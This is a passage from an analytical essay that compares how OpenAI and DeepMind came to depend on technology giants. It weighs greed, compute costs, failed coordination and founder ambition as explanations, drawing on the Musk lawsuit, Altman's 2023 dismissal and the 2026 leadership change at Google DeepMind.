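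Google later increased its control over DeepMind. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Fortune that the laboratory was losing some of its independence (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

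DeepMind, a company from the start, wanted to become more like a charity. OpenAI started as a charity and later formed a company. Both needed more money than they could raise alone, and both ended up depending on a technology giant. The cost of working at the frontier of AI easily explains this resemblance, but it is hard to see how the founders' greed could.

The comparison also suggests that OpenAI's founders were partly wrong about their rival. Musk thought DeepMind wanted "one mind to rule the world", but DeepMind's founders were asking Google for protection against control by one company, which was very close to OpenAI's own reason for existing. Askell and colleagues list this kind of error, overestimating how far other people's interests conflict with one's own, among the misconceptions that make cooperation harder. OpenAI's founders had a better case against Google itself, which refused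 DeepMind's request. Their fear of Hassabis may have been exaggerated, but he could not promise them much.

### Who blames what

Musk's lawyers blamed greed, and several of OpenAI's critics blame commerce more generally. The day after the verdict, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) argued in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* that "commercial interests prevailed" over OpenAI's mission. Their main evidence is Altman's dismissal in 2023. The nonprofit's board used its power to remove him, but he was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and employees.

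That is good evidence of how the 2019 company changed OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions by then, and many employees held shares, so people with money at stake could defeat the board that was supposed to control them. It is much weaker evidence of why OpenAI formed the company. Murray and Andhov wrote that Altman began looking for more money because training frontier models was extraordinarily expensive. So their account also starts with compute, and profit becomes the dominant force only later.

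Others blame a failure to coordinate. Scott Alexander and a later LessWrong post did so when they criticised OpenAI, and Russell did so in part at the trial. A failure to coordinate explains the early years much better than greed does, because OpenAI had no investors when it started.

"Failed coordination" is misleading if it suggests that anyone tried very hard to coordinate. Researchers at the two laboratories wrote a paper together in 2017, but the published emails of 2015 and 2016 contain no proposal to ask Google for an agreement on safety or speed, even though Musk had known Page for years. Altman also put off his letter on regulation. Google might have refused to discuss an agreement, and the founders may also have preferred a solution that put them in charge.

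Those who blame ambition can point to the doubts Brockman and Sutskever expressed about Altman's motives in 2017. Similarly, Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission, but added that this is normal for successful founders.

Some readers of the court emails suspect that Musk and Altman wanted to do the most important thing in the world and believed they would do it better than anybody else. On this view, they would have found a reason to distrust whoever was ahead, and Page's remark about "speciesists" merely gave them one. If so, they should have shown little interest in improving somebody else's laboratory. Altman's first emails fit this explanation, since he went straight to founding his own. Musk fits less well because he invested in DeepMind and tried to buy it before he helped to start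 a competitor, though the attempt to buy it could also reflect a desire for control.

In 2015, ambition and fear were both reasons to start a laboratory, so it would have been hard to tell which motivated the founders. The two motives conflicted in September 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever risked what they considered their best chance of success rather than let Musk have sole control of AGI.
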